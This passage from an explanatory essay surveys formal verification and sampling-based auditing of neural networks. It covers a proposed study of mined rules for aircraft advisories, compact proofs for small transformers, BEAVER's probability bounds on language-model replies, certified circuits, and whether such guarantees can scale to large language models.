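Participants would then look for faults by deciding, for each box or matching set of examples, whether the advice is always safe. The network-only group would get a plain description of the same kind of encounter. To make guessing less effective, anyone who answers "unsafe" would have to name an encounter where the advice is wrong, and a program would check it against the original table. Half of the boxes are sound, so a person who approves everything would score 50%. The researchers should therefore report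 missed faults and false alarms separately to show any bias towards accepting rules.

Two variations would test the main uncertainties about transfer. Labelling the inputs "A" to "E" without units for some participants would show how much the names contribute. The researchers could also tell only half of the participants that a verifier had proved the rules. If those participants miss more faults, the word "proved" falsely reassures them that the advice is right.

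The study would need far more people than the 2024 experiment. Suppose scores vary as much as they did there, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If they compare each of the other three groups with the network-only group and correct for three comparisons, they would need about 54 people per group. About one in six participants gave up in the 2024 experiment, so they would need to recruit about 64 per group, or 256 in total. The variations would need more people.

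Few organizations could find 256 aviation specialists, so a separate study with perhaps 20 of them would have to test each person twice. Half would first use rules on one network and then only the network itself on another, and the other half would work in the opposite order. The researchers should also swap which network is paired with each method. This would avoid the main weakness of the Bosch study, where practice and the change of system could have affected the result.

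A follow-up experiment on digits could show one group the pictures of boxes that Gopinath and colleagues suggested developers examine, and show another group ordinary training images with the same label. Both groups would then predict how the network classifies new, badly written digits.

The aircraft test would show that mined rules help if people who read them found more faults than people who only had the network, without raising many more false alarms. If the examples group did as well as the rules group, auditors could let a program process the rules and look only at the encounters it selects. If neither group did better than the people who only had the network, even short rules with named inputs would have failed under favourable conditions, and there would be little reason to expect rules about neurons to help people who read them.

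## What property mining would need to work on large language models

Nobody appears to have mined a property of a large language model and then proved it. The CLIP experiment came closest, but it included no attempt to prove the rules. Proofs exist for very small networks of the same type, so it makes sense to start with those and then ask what a large model would require.

Language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of values. An attention head combines information from different positions in the text. It gives each position i a score s_i, converts the scores into weights exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of what the positions contribute.

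### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and, based on the published dimensions, 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

They found a simple mechanism by studying one network closely, then confirmed it with measurements on all 151. A number that is larger by one gets an attention score about 1.24 higher, which multiplies its relative weight by roughly 3.4. The network then copies the number with the most weight. In the sequence 39, 40, 39, 39, which is a difficult case, the 40 still gets a majority of the weight, 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 3) = 53%.

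The aim was to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible input sequences. Such a proof covers whether the network's answers are correct, whereas the proofs about digits cover only which label the network gives. It is possible because a simple formula gives the right answer for every sequence.

A brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In 5, 12, 40, 9, both 5 and 12 draw attention away from 40, but together they can't do more damage than two copies of the worse one. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on this sequence if it is right on every simplified one that has the same maximum and last number and at most one other number from the sequence, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. Even shorter proofs don't check every combination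 of three numbers, and assume the worst about the cases they skip.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| No combinations of three numbers | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

Moving from brute force to simplified sequences makes the proof four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the bound by another 25 percentage points.

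### How small errors make a bound worthless

Regrouping the terms that depend on the same number doubles the bound in the table because it avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's worst case separately gives a total of 0.

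But researchers can regroup terms only if they know how the parts are related. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one simple pattern dominates the product. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the bound became trivial. They call this "compounding structureless errors", and speculate that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

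### Whether understanding comes before the proof

A brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, because it treats the network as a black box. Gross and colleagues conclude that "shorter proofs seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". Their evidence is stronger for "require" than for "provide". They worked out the mechanism before writing the proofs, and among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that more closely fitted the simplified account of the mechanism. The proofs also provided a few facts, such as that one path through the network hardly depends on the last number, but the researchers acknowledge that they gained no qualitatively new insights.

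We may learn more from failed proofs. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. These networks are not transformers, but the method of proof is similar. A program builds an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others. The program then counts the inputs for which this margin is larger than any possible difference between the idealized network's outputs and the real network's.

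An explanation from earlier work gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time brute force took. It gave 0% for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these turned out to work differently from the explanation. The 55 networks that showed no such differences had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average of 50.4%.

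A more common check is to alter parts of a network and observe the effect. Wu and colleagues tried this on a network for which the earlier explanation can't be right, and the results resembled those reported in support of that explanation. Attempting a proof was therefore the more demanding test. But a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because an overly conservative step in the proof can also cause it.

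*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods. Auditors could use compact proofs to grade a developer's account of a network, even if they learn nothing from reading the proofs.

The networks that find the largest number lack the layers of neurons that follow attention in a standard transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained one such layer, with 512 ReLU neurons, in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The layer's output differs from this account by 3% to 5%, but without trying every input, the researchers could prove only that the error is at most 48% to 70%, a limit 11 to 16 times the actual error. They count any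 limit below 100% as informative. If the limit is this loose for one layer, a proof about a dozen layers would probably be useless.

### A postcondition for open-ended text

A digit classifier has ten possible outputs, so "the label is 5" is a complete postcondition. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of replies, and no formula separates the harmful ones from the rest.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) replace the missing formula with a fixed program that takes a complete reply and returns yes or no. Of their three programs, one searches for any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron correspondence, another applies rules for detecting insecure code, and the last uses a separate classifier to detect toxic text. The address search tests exactly what an auditor wants to know. A reply can pass either of the other two checks and still be insecure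 or offensive, and the researchers state that their guarantees are relative to the chosen program.

Language models choose each token at random according to probabilities, so BEAVER puts limits on the chance of a passing reply. It explores possible replies to one prompt, starting with the most probable. If the complete replies it has found that pass have a combined probability of 55%, and those that fail have 15%, the other 30% could pass or fail, so the chance of a passing reply is between 55% and 85%. These limits are valid whenever the search stops.

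The largest model in these tests was Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion weights. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a passing reply was provably below 90%, and as safe if it was provably at least 90%, so a safe prompt could still get a failing reply up to one time in ten. On toxicity, BEAVER proved that 279 of 300 prompts were risky for this model. A sampling method that was also required to give certain results proved this for only 34.

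That comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is. On average, at least 76% of the model's replies to the toxicity prompts fail. If an auditor draws two replies to a prompt and both fail, that is good evidence that the failure rate exceeds 10%, because at a rate of 10% or less, two failures would occur at most 1% of the time. Exact limits are more useful when failures are rare, but in those cases the search often ends without an answer. On insecure code, between 40% and 54% of the prompts remained undecided for each of the five models.

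The replies were also very short, at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible replies grows rapidly with length. Each result covers only one prompt. A mined rule would need a precondition that describes many prompts at once, which BEAVER lacks.

A postcondition should apply to a model's final answer rather than to the reasoning that some models write before it, because the answer can be risky even when the reasoning passes a check. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such reasoning from two models. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

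### Units that mean more than neurons

Conditions on single neurons would be no easier to understand in a language model than in a digit classifier. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In CLIP, people could recognize only a minority of these features.

Sparse features would fit easily into mined rules. In the standard design, a feature's value is ReLU(w · h + b), where h is the list of values in the layer and w and b are learned. The condition "this feature is above 3" is therefore a single linear inequality in h, like a threshold on a neuron.

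Proving a rule made of such conditions is harder. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, has 768 values per token. Five inequalities constrain these values so little that a verifier would probably find a counterexample that no text could produce. Prophecy limits the values to the ranges seen in the supporting data, but a new prompt can easily produce a value outside at least one of the 768 ranges. The features also leave out part of the original values, and that part may affect the output. Yip and colleagues cite evidence that sparse features don't fully capture the structure of large models, and argue that researchers also need to explain how each layer turns its input features into output features.

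Rules could instead refer to circuits, which are small sets of a network's components that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a verifier to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood. On MNIST, circuits found by the usual sampling method had this property only 19% of the time. The provable circuits always had it and were slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13, but finding one took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. The experiments covered only small image networks.

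The same paper shows that a circuit can contain unnecessary components even when removing any single component breaks it. Suppose component 1 computes the right answer by itself, while components 2 and 3 change it in ways that cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so testing them one at a time doesn't reveal that components 2 and 3 can be removed together. Activation patterns don't have this problem, because dropping conditions from a rule never makes it easier to prove. The paper identifies conditions under which circuits avoid the problem too.

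Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, work with the smallest GPT-2 but guarantee something else. The circuit that researchers find often depends on which example inputs they happen to use. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability p, search for the circuit again, and repeat this many times. If a component's status is the same in more than a share τ of the runs, it is certified to withstand r changes to the examples, where

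r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples would not change the decision about that component. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence and makes a circuit less likely to be an accident of the examples, but it doesn't establish what the model will do on any prompt.

### Verifiers that handle attention

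Fixing which neurons are on or off makes a simple ReLU network linear, but not a transformer. Attention remains nonlinear because its scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and the attention weights involve exponentials. A verifier therefore has to bound these operations with simpler functions, which introduces error at each layer. Size is a problem even without attention, as the unproved patterns for VGG-19 show.

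*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with all of its 124 million weights, still predicts the same next token when the numerical representation of the input changes slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples using a safety multiplier of 2. It had certified 54% with a multiplier of 1.5, but some of those certificates were wrong, and the increase to 2 removed all the observed failures. A proof would not need a margin chosen by looking at test cases, so it is safer to regard these certificates as empirically validated than as proven. A radius this small is also unlikely to include the representation of a second real prompt.

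*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes the model easier to verify instead. It replaces one selected mechanism in a GPT-2-scale model with a short symbolic program, adjusts the model around the program, and proves several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit on 1,280 fixed prompts. An auditor could establish some of these properties, such as agreement with the program on every prompt, by running all 1,280. The proof adds a guarantee for small continuous changes, which running the prompts could not provide. The paper states that it does not verify the unmodified GPT-2, so the result would help an auditor only if the developer deployed the modified version.

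*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using formal language theory to predict what different transformer designs can and cannot do. Such limits could rule out some claims about a model, but an auditor usually needs to know what a particular set of trained weights does.

### Coverage on real prompts

Measuring coverage doesn't require a verifier, but the rule has to specify a position in the text, because a transformer has a separate list of values for every token. If the rule tests only the prompt's last token, each prompt clearly either satisfies it or doesn't. If any token can satisfy the rule, almost every long prompt might do so, which would inflate the rule's coverage.

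The choice of prompts matters more. Gross and colleagues treated every sequence of four numbers as equally likely, which is reasonable for a made-up task. Wadhwa and colleagues combined benchmark requests with instructions designed to make models misbehave. An auditor can't use either set of prompts to measure how often a rule would apply to the questions people ask a deployed assistant. That requires a sample of actual use, which the developer holds and may be unable to share for privacy reasons. A rule's coverage in a programming tool also won't carry over to a medical one, even if both use the same model.

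### Access to the weights

What an auditor can check depends on how much of the model the developer reveals:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Replies only | Sample replies and test rules about the wording of prompts |
| Next-token probabilities | Put exact limits on the chance of a failing reply, as Wadhwa and colleagues do |
| Internal values | Mine rules and measure their coverage |
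| Weights | Prove a rule, or check somebody else's proof |

Outsiders can't use BEAVER on models they can reach only through an online interface. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the developers of such models use it internally. They also suggest publishing certified failure rates alongside open-weight models, so that anyone who adopts a model can recompute them. With a closed model, an outside auditor would have to trust the developer's calculation or work inside the company.

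Even full access to the weights may not be enough, because deployed assistants also have hidden instructions, filters and settings for choosing tokens. BEAVER's results hold only for the raw model at one of those settings.

### Sampling instead of proving

An auditor can test a rule that nobody can prove by drawing n new prompts at random from those that satisfy its precondition. If a share p of such prompts violate the rule's postcondition, the chance of seeing no violation in the sample is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. If the auditor sees no violation, the violation rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

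The auditor needs about 3,000 matching prompts to show that the violation rate is below 0.1%. If the rule covers 1% of prompts, finding that many matches takes about 300,000 prompts. When the precondition concerns only the prompt, the model has to reply to only the 3,000 that match. Somebody then has to judge those replies, and if the judge misses half of all violations, the auditor needs twice as many matching prompts.

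One observed violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need about 475,000 prompts to reach the same conclusion. Testing many rules also takes more prompts, because some bad rules will pass by luck. For 95% confidence in 100 rules together, each rule needs about 7,600 matches without a violation. If each rule matches 1% of prompts, that takes about 760,000 prompts, but the same prompts can test every rule.

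A violation rate below 0.1% may still be too high. If an assistant receives ten million prompts a day, a rule with 1% coverage applies to 100,000 of them, and the test would allow up to 100 violations a day. The test also does not measure violations in the other 99% of prompts.

The prompts must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to find or adjust the rule. The GPT-2 certificates don't meet this condition. The researchers report no observed errors with the final, larger multiplier on 150 samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model, but these are the same samples on which increasing the multiplier removed the errors. The result therefore doesn't support the error rate below 2% that 150 fresh samples without errors would normally suggest.

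The calculation also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. If the prompts that cause violations become 50 times as common among those that match the rule, a limit of 0.1% on the violation rate becomes 5%. A new group of users, a new language or a change in the assistant's hidden instructions could cause this. The auditor can't bound the increase without knowing which prompts cause violations, and the test found none.

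The calculation is useless against attackers because they don't draw prompts at random. A prompt that would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations has almost no chance of appearing in the test, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Including known attacks in the sample helps only with those attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues included them and found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in their adversarial collection about email addresses were risky for each of the five models. This is convincing evidence of a problem, but a result near 0% would have been weaker evidence of safety, since someone could still invent an attack that the collection lacked.

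A proof over a region of inputs avoids this weakness because it covers inputs chosen by an attacker as well as ordinary ones. This is the main reason to want proofs for language models, but it applies only if the region contains the prompts an attacker can send.

### Can formal guarantees reach this scale?

Optimists can point to rapid progress. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proved results about networks with 8,320 weights, and two years later researchers certified predictions of a model 15,000 times larger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that its method will reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Developers could also design models to be easier to verify, and if AI systems learn to find mechanisms and write proofs, expert labour will be less of a constraint. To handle accumulating errors, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how they typically combine instead of assuming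 the worst case. That might produce useful bounds for large models, but the bounds would no longer be guaranteed to hold against attackers.

Sceptics can reply that the guarantees became weaker as the models grew. The 2024 proofs covered every possible input to an unmodified network. The GPT-2 results cover either tiny neighbourhoods with a tuned safety margin or a modified model on a fixed list of prompts. BEAVER scales to models with 70 billion weights by considering one prompt at a time and very short replies. None of these results is a step towards proving a rule about all prompts of a certain kind, and there is still no definition of a harmful reply, which faster verifiers would not provide.

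On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about broad properties such as harmlessness. Narrow properties with an exact test, such as never revealing a listed email address, look more promising. But a developer can run such a test on every reply and block the failures without proving anything about the network. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter. A proof about the weights would still hold without the filter, but users can also retrain the model, and the proof would not apply to the new weights.
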